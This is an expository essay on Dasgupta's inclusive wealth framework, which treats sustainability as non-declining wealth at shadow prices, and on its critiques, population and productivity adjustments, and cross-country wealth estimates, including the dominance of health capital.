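# Partha Dasgupta's inclusive wealth framework and sustainability as non-declining wealth

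## What is inclusive wealth, and why should it not decline?

Inclusive wealth is the total value of an economy's capital assets, including its machines, roads and buildings, the skills of its people, and natural assets such as forests, minerals and fisheries. Each asset is valued at a price that reflects how much one more unit of it would add to the well-being of people now and in the future. This price may differ greatly from the market price. Partha Dasgupta, an economist at Cambridge, developed the idea from about 2000 onward with Karl-Göran Mäler of the Beijer Institute of Ecological Economics in Stockholm, Kenneth Arrow of Stanford, and other economists and ecologists. Their central claim is that a society's development is sustainable at a given time if and only if its inclusive wealth, at constant prices, is not falling.

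The claim concerns whether a society is leaving its successors the means to live at least as well as it does. In 1987 the World Commission on Environment and Development (the Brundtland Commission) defined sustainable development as meeting present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs". Dasgupta (2011), in *Inclusive National Accounts*, read this as a statement about assets. He reasoned that later generations will need productive assets to provide their food, clothing and shelter, so each generation should leave a productive base at least as large, relative to population, as the one it inherited. He also noted that this is a weak requirement, because needs are only the basic part of well-being, and a country could meet the Commission's definition and still do much worse than it is able to.

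Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the final goods and services an economy produces in a year, cannot show whether the economy's productive base is shrinking. GDP is a flow, measured in dollars per year, while a productive base is a stock. GDP is also "gross", meaning that statisticians subtract nothing for the assets that production wore out or used up. Dasgupta (2008), in *The Welfare Economic Theory of Green National Accounts*, traced the measure's rise to the 1930s, when governments in a depression needed a gauge of economic activity. People came to treat it as a gauge of welfare only after the war. He illustrated the problem by imagining an economy whose only asset is a cake that keeps but does not grow. If people eat a larger slice each year for some years, GDP, which equals the slice, rises every year while the cake shrinks.

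The United Nations' Human Development Index has the same weakness. It combines GDP per head with life expectancy and literacy but leaves out natural assets. In *Wealth as a Criterion for Sustainable Development*, Dasgupta and Mäler (2001) used World Bank data on the poorest regions and found that countries with good records on output per head or on this index had become less wealthy, a few of them alarmingly so.

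### From sustaining consumption to sustaining wealth

Economists had worked on the problem before. In 1974 Robert Solow studied an economy that runs on produced capital (machines, buildings, infrastructure) and an exhaustible resource, and found conditions under which consumption could stay above zero forever. In 1977 John Hartwick showed that holding consumption at its highest constant level requires investment in produced capital to equal, at every moment, the value of the resource being used up. In 1999 Kirk Hamilton of the World Bank and Michael Clemens estimated net investment for over 120 countries, counting education as a gain, and the depletion of forests and minerals and the build-up of carbon dioxide as losses.

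Solow and Hartwick wanted to sustain consumption, or the well-being of whoever is alive at the time. In *Intertemporal Welfare Economics in Imperfect Economies*, Dasgupta and Mäler (2001) argued that this is the wrong thing to track, because current well-being can rise as a result of people neglecting to build machines and depleting nature. They proposed tracking a sum that also includes the well-being of future generations.

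The resulting measure of assets has gone by three names, all for the same quantity. *Are We Consuming Too Much?* (Arrow, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2004) called it "genuine wealth", and *Sustainability and the measurement of wealth* (Arrow, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2012) called it "comprehensive wealth". Dasgupta used "inclusive wealth" in 2007, hoped in 2008 that "comprehensive" would prevail because it was more vivid, and by 2011 was writing about inclusive accounts again.

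### The theory for a constant population

Suppose that population is constant and that technology does not improve of its own accord; both assumptions have to go before anyone can apply the theory to real countries. Let C(s) be everything people consume at date s, including leisure, health services and whatever nature supplies directly, and let U(C(s)) be the well-being they get from it. Intergenerational well-being at date t is then

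V(t) = ∫ₜ^∞ U(C(s)) e^(−δ(s−t)) ds.

V adds up well-being from now into the indefinite future, giving less weight to later dates according to the pure time discount rate, δ. If δ is 2 percent a year, well-being 35 years from now counts for about half as much as well-being today. Choosing δ is an ethical decision, and economists have long disagreed about it. Frank Ramsey argued for a rate of zero in 1928, and Tjalling Koopmans showed in 1960 that a zero rate can produce paradoxes. Arrow and colleagues wrote that using the formula does not require accepting classical utilitarianism, since U can stand for any social value placed on consumption.

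What people will consume depends on the assets they have now and on how the economy will use them. Dasgupta and Mäler described that use with a "resource allocation mechanism", a rule that takes today's stocks and returns a forecast of all future consumption, extraction and investment. The rule reflects property rights, taxes, social norms, corruption and household saving habits. Once the mechanism is fixed, today's stocks K₁, K₂ and so on determine the forecast, and the forecast determines V, so V is a function of the stocks. The next step also requires forecasting how the future would differ if the stocks were slightly larger or smaller.

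The shadow price of an asset is the change in V that one more unit of it would bring:

pᵢ = ∂V/∂Kᵢ.

A wetland, for example, raises V by purifying water and by being a place people enjoy, and its shadow price covers both. The shadow price also depends on the whole forecast. If a country is on course to drain most of its wetlands, the remaining ones will be scarce, which gives a wetland a high shadow price today, though a large δ would reduce this effect. Dasgupta expressed the gap between an asset's shadow price and its market price as the value of its externalities, the costs and benefits that fall on people outside the transaction. The gap can be large enough to make the shadow price negative while the market price is positive. Where anyone may overfish a shared stock, an extra trawler can sell for a good price and still lower V.

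Inclusive wealth is the sum of all stocks at their shadow prices, W = Σ pᵢKᵢ. The main result then follows from the chain rule of calculus:

dV/dt = Σ (∂V/∂Kᵢ)(dKᵢ/dt) = Σ pᵢ (dKᵢ/dt).

The right-hand side is inclusive investment, the sum of the changes in all stocks, each valued at its current shadow price. V rises exactly when inclusive investment is positive and falls exactly when it is negative.

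The prices must stay constant in this comparison. If half a forest burns and the shadow price of the remaining trees doubles, the forest's total value is unchanged even though people are worse off. At a constant price, the measured value falls with the stock. Dasgupta showed that over a longer period, the change in V equals the change in wealth minus the capital gains on assets during that period.

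The proof is short, and in one sense it proves very little. The proposition is an equivalence, and Dasgupta himself wrote that it "has no empirical content". Statisticians can use it to replace an integral over an infinite future, which nobody can observe, with a list of changes in stocks, which they can sometimes count, and a list of prices. The difficulty of the original problem then lies in determining those prices.

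### Economies that are far from optimal

Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal had already published an early version of the result in 1979, and Hamilton and Clemens proved it in 1999, both for economies that maximize V. Market prices are shadow prices in an optimal economy with a full set of markets, which makes measurement look easy, but few people would describe any actual country's economy that way.

Dasgupta and Mäler (2000), in *Net national product, wealth, and social well-being*, dropped the assumption that the economy is well run. The chain rule works for any V that changes smoothly with the stocks, whether the forecast describes a well-run economy or a corrupt and wasteful one. The smoothness condition may not hold near thresholds in nature. Shadow prices measure how much an extra unit of an asset would change V in the economy as people actually run it. The 2001 paper extended the argument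 to policy: a small project is worth doing if it adds to wealth at these prices.

A simple economy from that 2001 paper illustrates how the sustainability test works even when households do not save optimally. Its only asset is capital, which each year produces output equal to a quarter of the stock and depreciates by 5 percent. Households save a fixed share of output out of habit. The stock grows if they save more than 20 percent and shrinks if they save less. For convenience, we can also assume that well-being is the logarithm of consumption and that δ is 5 percent. If households save 30 percent, capital grows by 2.5 percent a year, so wealth and V both rise and development is sustainable. But an extra unit of capital adds 3.5 times as much to V as an extra unit of consumption does, so these households are saving far too little. In an optimizing economy, the two contributions would be equal.

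### How substitution enters through prices

An economy has two assets, machines and forest. In one year it adds 6 machines, each with a shadow price of 2, and loses 3 units of forest, each with a shadow price of 3. Inclusive investment is 12 − 9 = 3, so V rises. If the shadow price of forest is 5 instead, the same physical changes give 12 − 15 = −3, so V falls. The break-even shadow price of forest is 4, the value of two machines.

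In 2007, the ecological economist Herman Daly and others objected that adding up assets this way assumes machines and skills can always replace nature. Dasgupta called this a misconception. The sum is linear, but its prices depend on how well one asset can substitute for another, now and later. The price of forest stays low if machines can do most of what a forest does. Otherwise it rises as the forest shrinks, perhaps from 3 to 5, and an exchange of forest for machines that once raised V begins to lower it. Near a dangerous threshold, the price could become so high that no feasible number of machines would compensate for further loss. Dasgupta and Mäler concluded more generally that if substitution is limited and an economy is profligate with its resources, it will eventually be unable to achieve positive inclusive investment.

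The reply is logically sound, but it helps in practice only if the accountant has a price that contains this information. Arrow and colleagues acknowledged that markets typically underprice natural capital, so estimates at market prices tend to make investment look too high. They also warned that broad categories can hide a local bottleneck, such as a water hole for which a poor village has no substitute. An accountant who enters 3 where the true price is 5 has assumed easy substitution, even though the theory does not require it.

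### What passing the test does not guarantee

V is a total over time, so it can rise even when some of its parts will later fall. In 1994 the economists Geir Asheim and John Pezzey independently found paths on which inclusive investment is positive for a time even though consumption already exceeds what the economy could sustain forever. These paths were optimal under a constant discount rate, so mismanagement did not cause the unsustainable consumption.

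Asheim (2008), in *The relationship between welfare measures and indicators of sustainable development*, gave a starker example. Output comes from produced capital and a mineral. At first, people consume a constant amount and invest in machines worth exactly as much as the mineral they deplete, so inclusive investment is zero and the economy passes the test of non-declining wealth. Later, consumption jumps and people begin to run down the machines. Finally, both stocks are gone and consumption stays at zero. No trader could profit by moving extraction from one date to another, so this path does not result from a simple market mistake. With suitable numbers, even the modest consumption of the first phase is more than the economy could have sustained. The economy passes because the boom offsets the collapse in present value. The mineral's price also contributes, because it is lower in the first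 phase than it would be on a path that provided for distant generations.

Pezzey showed in 2004 that, on a path that maximizes discounted well-being, negative inclusive investment does imply that the current level of well-being cannot last, although positive investment does not imply that it can. Asheim showed that even the first implication fails in general, using a path on which investment is negative for a while even though the economy could have sustained its level of consumption. The test is exact about V but only approximate about whether people can keep their present standard of living, and it is somewhat more reliable when it indicates that they cannot.

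Passing the test today also does not guarantee passing it later. Dasgupta and Mäler considered requiring that V not fall at any future date, but rejected this as "a phenomenally strict requirement". They argued that decision makers can reasonably be satisfied if their own choices do not damage the prospects of those who come next, since they will have no say over what people choose in the distant future. This view of responsibility is defensible, but it means that each generation has to repeat the test.

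Sustainability also differs from optimality, since a path can have either property without the other. The habitual savers in the toy economy are on a sustainable path that is far from the best available. To show that an optimal path can be unsustainable, Arrow and colleagues pointed to an economy Solow had studied, in which output is a Cobb-Douglas function of produced capital and an exhaustible resource, with each input raised to a fixed power. Solow showed that sustainable development is feasible there if capital's exponent is larger than the resource's. Dasgupta and Heal showed in 1979 that if δ is above zero, consumption on the path that maximizes V still falls toward zero in the long run, because even a small discount rate gives the very distant future very little weight.

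Secure property rights and pollution taxes, the usual remedies for inefficiency, can bring an economy closer to its optimum without making it sustainable. Similarly, a project can pass a cost-benefit test because it raises V today, yet lower V later. An economy that depends heavily enough on exhaustible resources may have no sustainable path.

### Two objections to shadow prices

The 2012 paper appeared with comments from other economists, two of which addressed its foundations. Solow (2012), in *A few comments on ‘Sustainability and the measurement of wealth’*, observed that its shadow prices are marginal rates of substitution, which describe how much of one asset would make up for the well-being lost with another. He thought marginal rates of transformation, which describe how much of one thing production can turn into another, were just as fundamental over long periods. Future consumption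 depends on whether skilled people can replace depleted resources in production, and he suspected that the calculations contained a hidden assumption about this.

In their reply, *Sustainability and the measurement of wealth*, Arrow, Dasgupta and colleagues (2013) called the use of rates of substitution a virtue. Rates of substitution and transformation coincide only on an optimal path. On any other path, only the rate of substitution measures how a change in assets affects well-being. The changes in their data had already happened, so they were clearly feasible.

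They were right about the theory, since production possibilities already shape the forecast and therefore the slope of V. But Solow's suspicion had some basis. They added that they had used market prices as the shadow prices of produced capital, "assuming implicitly" that markets had gathered the relevant information about which futures were feasible. For human and natural capital, they had assumed that the forecasts were feasible. If investors are wrong about what can replace oil or fresh water, the accounts will be wrong in the same way.

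Smulders (2012), in *An arrow in the Achilles’ heel of sustainability and wealth accounting*, also questioned the need to assess well-being through prices and wealth. A consistent set of shadow prices requires a model of the whole economy and its future, and anyone who had such a model could use it to calculate well-being over a long horizon (V) directly. Dasgupta had conceded this logic in 2008, when he remarked that if statisticians could by some miracle estimate V, they should use it and forget the rest.

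Arrow and colleagues answered that the two methods complement each other. A simulation is only as good as its assumptions about technology and behavior. Market prices are also imperfect, but they carry information from another source, so we should learn more from using both than from using one. This defense is sensible, but in making it they concede that the prices in the published estimates do not come from the forecast that defines them in the theory. They are mostly market prices, corrected where the authors knew them to be badly wrong.

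Smulders also suggested that statisticians publish the shadow prices alongside the growth of wealth, which would take little extra work. A falling price for produced capital and a rising one for depleted resources would signal danger even while total wealth was still growing.

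## Are countries consuming too much once population and technology are counted?

A rise in inclusive wealth means a rise in intergenerational well-being (V) only if population and technology stay fixed. When population grows, total wealth can rise while wealth per person falls. India's population grew by about 2 percent a year between 1970 and 2000, so its wealth had to grow at the same rate just to keep wealth per person constant. Better technology can offset this, since people who learn to get more out of the same assets can become better off even if the assets shrink a little.

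### Sharing wealth among more people

When population changes, V depends on the number of people as well as on the capital stocks. Extra people reduce each person's share of consumption, but they also work, and on some ethical views their lives add to V directly. A sum of changes in capital stocks misses these effects. *The genuine savings criterion and the value of population* (Arrow, Dasgupta and Mäler, 2003) therefore treats population as another stock with its own shadow price.

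That price depends on how V counts people. Total utilitarianism multiplies the well-being of the average person at each date by the number of people alive, then adds up over time. In 2001 Dasgupta proposed an alternative, dynamic average utilitarianism, which divides this total by the discounted number of people:

V(t) = ∫ₜ^∞ N(s) U(c(s)) e^(−δ(s−t)) ds / ∫ₜ^∞ N(s) e^(−δ(s−t)) ds.

Here N(s) is population at date s and c(s) is consumption per person. One way to motivate the formula is to imagine choosing a future for society without knowing when you will be born. You would care about the average life, and you might discount later lives because humanity could die out before they begin.

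If policy cannot affect population, the same policy is best whether we use the total or the average, because the denominator is the same for every policy. But the choice matters a great deal for sustainability, which compares V at different dates, because the denominator changes between those dates.

Under dynamic average utilitarianism, V is non-declining exactly when inclusive wealth per person is non-declining, provided that three conditions hold:

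- Population changes at a constant rate.
- Consumption per person does not depend on population size, though it may depend on capital per person.
- Production has constant returns to scale, so that doubling every input doubles output.

We can see why by letting population grow at a constant rate n. Today's population then cancels from the top and bottom of the formula, leaving

V(t) = (δ − n) ∫ₜ^∞ U(c(s)) e^(−(δ−n)(s−t)) ds.

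The other two conditions make future consumption per person depend only on today's capital per person. V is then a function of capital per person alone, and the chain rule applies as before. The integrals converge only if δ is larger than n.

These are strong conditions. Arrow, Dasgupta and Mäler wrote that population growth "obviously is not and cannot be" exponential, so the first condition cannot literally hold for any country. Constant returns are also hard to believe for nature. Dasgupta and Mäler needed them for the natural growth of resources as well as for production, so a forest twice the size would always have to grow twice as fast, however crowded the trees became.

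Yamaguchi (2017), in *Wealth and population growth under dynamic average utilitarianism*, worked out the sustainability test without assuming constant population growth. Wealth must grow at least as fast as the discounted sum of present and future population, the denominator in Dasgupta's formula. If population growth is constant, this sum grows at the same rate as the population, so the test is whether wealth per person is non-declining. If population growth is slowing, the sum grows more slowly than today's population, and the test is easier to pass.

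Using data for twenty countries from 1990 to 2008, Yamaguchi found that the verdict changed for Colombia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Venezuela. In South Africa, the rate at which wealth had to grow fell from about 1.4 to 0.8 percent a year over the period. The results also depended on the discount rate: only Nigeria and Russia failed at 2 percent, while four countries that passed at 5 percent, including Australia, failed at 8 percent. Yamaguchi had to use the measured value of wealth in place of V, so these results are better evidence of how sensitive the test is than of which countries were sustainable.

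### What an extra person is worth

Under total utilitarianism, wealth per person is not enough to judge sustainability, even in an economy where it would suffice for the average. Dasgupta and Mäler showed that in such an economy the change in total V equals the value of the change in capital per person plus n times V. The accountant therefore needs to know whether V is positive, which requires deciding how good a life must be for its existence to add value. Dasgupta and Mäler preferred the average partly because it avoids this question.

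Asheim (2003), in *Green national accounting with a changing population*, examined how population growth affects total well-being. Suppose each person's well-being is the logarithm of their consumption, relative to the level at which life is neutral. If an extra person shares a fixed amount of total consumption, total well-being rises only if consumption per person is above about 2.7 times the neutral level. Below that, the loss to everyone else outweighs the newcomer's gain, although the newcomer's work may make up the difference. Population growth is thus more likely to have a negative value in poor societies, but a different choice of neutral level can change whether the value is positive or negative.

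The way population is valued greatly affects the results, so anyone who reports wealth per person is taking a side in this dispute. When Yamaguchi valued population change, one year's change was worth roughly ten to a hundred times the change in wealth per person, under both total and dynamic average utilitarianism. Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2025) found something similar for consumption. Counting the number of people as well as how much each consumes, they estimated that welfare around the world has grown by more than 6 percent a year on average since 1960, compared with 2 percent for consumption per person. Mexico and South Africa rose sharply in the growth rankings, while China, Germany and Japan fell.

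### Adding technology

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that measured inputs do not explain. Economists usually take its growth as a sign of better knowledge and institutions. To bring it into the wealth test, Arrow and colleagues in 2004 wrote output as

Y = A K^α,

where K is all capital combined, A is TFP, and α is the elasticity of output with respect to capital, the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1 percent. They assumed an economy that saves nothing on balance, so K stays constant while A grows at a rate γ. If A were 1 percent higher today, consumption would be 1 percent higher at every future date. Achieving the same gain with capital would take 1/α percent more of it. TFP growth of γ is therefore worth as much as capital growth of γ/α, and this is the amount they added to the growth rate of wealth.

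Arrow and colleagues set α at 0.58, the sum of the exponents on human and produced capital in a production function that Peter Klenow and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare estimated in 1997. Each percentage point of TFP growth then counts as 1.72 points of wealth growth. The production function left out natural capital, and Arrow and colleagues calculated that giving it a 10 percent share would raise α to 0.62 and lower the multiplier to 1.61.

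Omitting nature can distort the estimate more through γ. Suppose output grows by 3 percent a year, and growth in machines and skills accounts for 2 points of that. Extraction of timber and ore rises by 5 percent a year, and a 1 percent rise in extraction adds 0.1 percent to output, so extraction accounts for another half point. True TFP growth is the remaining 0.5 percent. A statistician with no record of the timber and ore will report 1 percent, counting the faster extraction as new knowledge, and the adjustment will turn the extra half point into almost 0.9 points of wealth growth. Arrow and colleagues found that energy extraction tended to grow faster than GDP over the three decades they studied, which suggests that their TFP figures were too high.

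In 2001 Dasgupta and Mäler had been harsher about the residual, the part of output growth that growth in inputs doesn't explain. They compared an everlasting residual to "manna from heaven" and thought it better to assume none, counting research spending as investment in knowledge instead. They noted that in 1957 Solow had found that growth in inputs explained only 12 percent of the growth in US output per hour between 1909 and 1949, but that little was left unexplained once later researchers measured capital more carefully and included education. They accepted that the residual could be positive for a while after a government removed bad regulations, or negative during civil strife.

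In their 2012 study, Arrow and colleagues treated time as a capital asset to capture changes that happen on their own. Solow found this odd because nobody decides how much time passes. He also wondered how anyone could observe "the shadow price of t in Brazil".

In their 2013 reply, Arrow and colleagues showed that measuring capital in efficiency units gives the same answer as treating time as an asset. They defined X = A^(1/α) K, which turns the production function into Y = X^α. The economy then has one asset, quality-adjusted capital X, which grows at the growth rate of K plus γ/α, where γ is the growth rate of A.

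This answers Solow's objection to the concept, but someone still has to estimate γ and assume that it will continue. The reply also reopened the choice of α. If K really includes all capital, α should be close to 1 when population is constant, and the adjustment shrinks to γ. But an economy with α equal to 1, rising TFP and a fixed saving rate grows ever faster, without limit. Arrow and colleagues conceded that this was awkward unless saving was very low.

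### Is consumption above its optimal level?

The 2004 study *Are We Consuming Too Much?* came out of discussions among eleven economists and ecologists who hoped to reconcile two intuitions. Industrial output grew by a factor of 40 during the twentieth century, energy use by 16 and the annual fish catch by 35, which worried many ecologists. Economists could answer that earlier generations had also left behind machines, research and education. The group asked whether consumption was higher than the level that would maximize V and, separately, whether V was falling.

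For the first question they compared the market return on investment with the social rate of interest on consumption, the return that society should require before giving up consumption today. If the market return is higher, people are passing up investments worth making, and so consuming too much. The social rate is

r = δ + ηg,

where g is the growth rate of consumption and η measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people become richer. Arrow and colleagues took δ to be between 0 and 0.5 percent, η between 2 and 4, and g about 1.5 percent, which gave them a range of 3.0 to 6.5 percent for r.

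Private capital in the United States earned a real return of 7.0 percent, and equities earned 7.4 percent from 1970 to 2000, which suggests too little saving. Treasury bills returned only 1.6 percent, which suggests too much. The authors thought a risk-free rate was the right comparison, so they concluded that the exercise gave little support to the claim of overconsumption.

They found better evidence of excessive consumption in market distortions. People cannot pool investment risks perfectly, and taxes on capital income reduce the reward for saving. Both tend to raise current consumption. The clearest problem, in their view, was that natural resources are too cheap. Insecure property rights encourage owners to extract quickly, polluters do not pay for the damage they cause, and many governments subsidize resource use. A World Bank survey of fossil fuel, electricity and water prices in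 32 developing countries found that subsidies held prices below cost in all but three. The International Energy Agency estimated that charging the full cost of energy would cut its use by 7 percent in India, 9 percent in China and 16 percent in Russia.

Underpricing natural resources makes both machines and consumer goods cheaper, so it need not reduce investment in produced capital. But it speeds up depletion, which probably leaves inclusive investment too low. "Are We Consuming Too Much?" claims only "some support" for the view that consumption exceeded its optimal share of output. That caution seems right to us, because the result of the interest-rate comparison depends heavily on which asset is used.

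### Was wealth per person falling?

To answer the second question, Arrow and colleagues extended Hamilton and Clemens's method to annual World Bank data from about 1970 to 2001. In India, for example, net investment in produced capital averaged 11.74 percent of GDP, and education spending added 3.29 percent. They subtracted 2.89 percent for energy depletion, 1.17 for damage from carbon dioxide at $20 a ton, 1.05 for forests and 0.46 for minerals. That left inclusive investment of 9.47 percent of GDP, allowing for rounding.

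"Are We Consuming Too Much?" multiplies each country's net investment, as a share of GDP, by the ratio of GDP to total wealth to get the growth rate of wealth. Nobody had measured that ratio, and published ratios of 0.20 to 0.30 omitted much human and natural capital, so the paper uses assumed values of 0.15 for poor and oil-rich countries and 0.20 for rich ones. India's net investment was 9.47 percent of GDP, so its wealth grew by 9.47 × 0.15 = 1.42 percent a year. Subtracting population growth of 1.99 percent gives −0.57 percent per person. TFP growth of 0.64 percent, divided by 0.58, adds 1.10 points, for a result of about 0.54 percent a year.

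The table gives their results for all nine countries and regions, in percent per year. The last column shows the results if the ratio of GDP to wealth is 0.10.

| Country or region | Wealth per person, before TFP | Wealth per person, after TFP | GDP per person | Wealth per person, after TFP, at a ratio of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | −1.09 | 0.30 | 1.88 | −0.15 |
| India | −0.57 | 0.54 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
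| Nepal | −0.24 | 0.63 | 1.86 | −0.09 |
| Pakistan | −1.35 | 0.59 | 2.21 | 0.03 |
| China | 2.06 | 8.33 | 7.77 | 6.79 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | −3.05 | −2.58 | −0.01 | −2.50 |
| Middle East and North Africa | −3.43 | −3.82 | 0.74 | −3.44 |
| United Kingdom | 1.30 | 2.29 | 2.19 | 1.49 |
| United States | 0.72 | 0.75 | 1.99 | −0.15 |

These figures cover the last three decades of the twentieth century and are not a guide to the same countries today. The worst results were for sub-Saharan Africa, where wealth per person was falling fast enough to halve about every 25 years, and for the Middle East and North Africa, where GDP per person rose while wealth per person fell by 3.82 percent a year. Energy depletion in the Middle East and North Africa averaged over 25 percent of GDP, so the result there depends heavily on how oil in the ground is valued. In both regions, the growth rate of wealth per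 person stays well below zero across the range of ratios the authors tried, from 0.10 to 0.25.

The results for South Asia are much weaker. In all four countries, wealth per head falls before the TFP adjustment and rises after it. Three years earlier, Dasgupta and Mäler had doubted whether TFP in the Indian subcontinent had grown at all, and without that growth wealth per head falls in all four. Even if we accept the TFP figures, setting α to 1 would leave the growth rate of wealth per head barely above zero in India and below zero in Bangladesh and Pakistan.

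A lower ratio of GDP to wealth has a similar effect, because the same investment then adds proportionally less to wealth. At a ratio of 0.10, the results for India, Bangladesh, Nepal and the United States all turn negative. India's printed figure of −0.01 is too close to zero to mean much, and applying the formula to the published inputs gives about +0.06. China passes comfortably either way, but TFP accounts for over 6 points of its 8.33 percent, and the authors warned that they had left out soil erosion and urban pollution.

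The two halves of the study are also in tension over δ. The per-person test needs δ to exceed the rate of population growth, which was above 1 percent in every country in the table except the United Kingdom. But in the interest-rate comparison, the authors favored a δ of no more than 0.5 percent. If population grew forever at India's rate and δ were that low, the integrals in dynamic average utilitarianism would not converge, and the test would have no meaning. Assuming that population growth will slow avoids this problem, but then wealth per person is no longer the exact measure.

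The accounts also omitted fisheries, soil, fresh water and biodiversity, and the authors gave no error ranges. They acknowledged that true inclusive investment might well be negative even where their estimate was positive, and that ecological thresholds made this more worrying.

### Who is consuming too much?

Arrow and colleagues warned against concluding that poor countries with falling wealth were overconsuming. Many of these countries produced both consumer goods and capital goods inefficiently, so their people both consumed and invested too little. Moving a larger share of output into investment could cause "considerable misery" among people who already had very little. The better remedy was to raise productivity.

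Rich countries with positive figures may still have been consuming too much. Poor countries often export resources at prices that leave out the damage from extracting them, which subsidizes consumers abroad. The lost forest or fishery is recorded in the exporter's accounts, if at all, so the importer's wealth looks healthier than it otherwise would. The study also charged all damage from carbon dioxide to the country that emitted it, although the harm falls on the whole world.

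The 2004 calculations treated growth rates as known and gave people no value beyond their own consumption. Pindyck (2024), in *Population, Productivity, and Sustainable Consumption*, let the return on capital and population growth vary randomly, required only that expected welfare not fall, and gave the existence of people a weight that could be positive or negative.

How much a society can sustainably consume depends heavily on the weight it gives to population size. Suppose capital earns a risk-free return of 6 percent a year, population grows by 2 percent a year, and extra people add nothing to output. With no weight on population, society can sustainably consume 4 percent of its wealth each year. With a weight of 0.2 it can consume 4.5 percent, and with 0.7 almost 9 percent. In both cases people become steadily poorer, but consumption still counts as sustainable because the growing number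 of people makes up for the shrinking wealth of each.

Risk lowers the share of wealth that a society can sustainably consume each year. If output rises in proportion to population and people have no separate value, the sustainable share is 6 percent when returns are certain but about 2 percent when they vary as much as the US stock market. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the share that maximizes welfare is about 4.5 percent, so a society following its best plan would consume too much to pass the sustainability test. Pindyck estimated the welfare loss from meeting the test at over 30 percent in this case and asked whether sustainability should be a goal at all. With a discount rate of zero, the optimal share also falls to about 2 percent, and the best plan passes the test.

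## What do later estimates show, and why does health dominate them?

The 2004 estimates relied on an assumed ratio of GDP to wealth and valued education at what governments spent on it. In 2012, Arrow and colleagues measured capital stocks directly for the United States, China, Brazil, India and Venezuela between 1995 and 2000. They also counted people's expected remaining years of life as an asset, which earlier accounts had left out. In the United States, this asset was worth about twenty times as much as all other capital combined.

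### Counting each stock

In 2011 the World Bank estimated total wealth from the top down, as the present value of future consumption. It then subtracted the assets it could measure and called the remainder intangible capital. Arrow and colleagues objected that forecasting steady growth in consumption already assumes that the economy is sustainable. Hamilton (2012), in *Comments on Arrow et al., ‘Sustainability and the measurement of wealth’*, replied that the Bank's method needs only a constant growth rate, which could be zero or negative. That is true, but the method still relies on a forecast of future consumption, when the question is whether consumption can be sustained.

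Arrow and colleagues valued oil, minerals and timber at the market price minus the cost of extraction. Oil sold for $20.21 a barrel on average. Extraction cost $17.73 in the United States and $4.34 in Venezuela, so a barrel underground was worth $2.48 in the United States and $15.87 in Venezuela. They also valued forests for recreation, erosion control and water filtration. They held other land constant because they had no data on changes in its use.

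"Sustainability and the Measurement of Wealth" assumes that a worker's human capital grows by 8.5 percent with each year of schooling, and values it at the discounted wages it would earn over the worker's remaining working years. A unit of human capital was worth over $100,000 in the United States and under $10,000 in China and India. The total includes all adults, so growth in the adult population raised Venezuela's human capital by about 12 percent even though average schooling fell slightly. For produced capital, the paper adds the assets residents owned abroad and subtracts the assets foreigners owned in the country.

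Two further adjustments account for effects between countries. The authors assumed that the scarcity value of oil rises by 5 percent a year, which makes owners of reserves richer and future buyers poorer. They credited the gain to countries with reserves and divided the loss among countries in proportion to their oil consumption. For carbon, they multiplied world emissions by $50 a ton, which came to $1.84 trillion over the five years, and charged each country for the share of the damage it would suffer. The shares were 9 percent for the United States, 5 percent for India, 2 percent for Brazil, and less than 1 percent each for China and Venezuela.

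The table shows the results without health, in percent per year. The authors added TFP growth one for one, instead of dividing it by 0.58 as they had in 2004.

| Country | Wealth per person, before TFP | TFP growth | Wealth per person, after TFP | GDP per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.22 | 1.48 | 1.70 | 2.93 |
| China | 2.92 | 2.71 | 5.63 | 7.60 |
| India | 0.86 | 1.84 | 2.70 | 3.99 |
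| Brazil | −0.01 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Venezuela | −0.79 | −2.12 | −2.94 | −1.20 |

Venezuela's final figure is −2.94 in one of the study's tables and −2.91 in another, but the difference doesn't change the conclusion. China did well mainly because its produced capital grew by 75 percent in five years. Brazil roughly broke even. Its investment in produced capital was less than half the value of the natural capital it lost, but more schooling and more adults made up the difference.

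The oil adjustment has a large effect on the results. By our calculation, leaving it out would raise US growth before TFP from 0.22 to about 0.55 percent a year and lower Venezuela's from −0.79 to about −2.2. The adjustment assumes that scarcity values rise at the rate of interest, a rule that describes efficient markets. Hamilton was surprised to find it in a study that had rejected the assumption that economies are optimal. He cited a 2009 review by John Livernois that found virtually no evidence for the rule in resource prices. Arrow and colleagues replied in 2013 that market prices also reflect discoveries and cheaper extraction, so the scarcity value is hard to see in them, and that any other rule would be just as ad hoc. Their reply supports the assumption only as a guess, so the results for oil exporters are at least as uncertain.

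### How a year of life gets its price

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) mostly from the extra pay workers receive for riskier jobs. A VSL of $6.3 million means that a person would pay about $63 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, so a person's VSL can exceed their wealth.

Arrow and colleagues took that figure from the US Environmental Protection Agency. For the other countries, they assumed that the VSL rises with the 0.6 power of GDP per person, which gave $2.4 million in Brazil, $2.1 million in Venezuela, $1.7 million in China and $1.3 million in India. They then calculated how many years the average person had left to live, discounting later years at 5 percent. The average American had about 16.07 discounted years left, the fewest of the five countries because Americans were older. Dividing $6.3 million by 16.07 gives about $392,000 per discounted year.

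From 1995 to 2000, falling death rates added an estimated 0.145 discounted years of life per American, worth about $57,000. Over the same period, produced capital per person rose by about $6,000 and human capital by $4,000. The mortality estimate assumes that death rates improved as much in those years as they did from 2000 to 2005, because comparable data for 1995 were unavailable.

Health capital came to $6.36 million of the $6.66 million in wealth per American, or about 95 percent. The growth rate of total wealth is an average of the growth rates of its parts, weighted by their value, so when health is included, total wealth grows at nearly the same rate as health. Health capital grew by between 0.1 and 0.3 percent a year in all five countries. Including it lowers China's growth rate before TFP from 2.92 to 0.13 percent and raises Venezuela's from −0.79 to 0.05 percent. Using a different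 value of a statistical life changes little. Even at $0.7 million, far below the estimates in the literature, health would still be more than twice as large as all other US capital.

### What does the value of a life include?

Solow compared the estimate of health capital with earnings. An American's earnings of $50,000 a year forever would be worth $1 million at a 5 percent interest rate, about one-sixth of that estimate. He did not want to call longevity a tail wagging the dog, but wanted to "understand better what it is that is wagging the dog".

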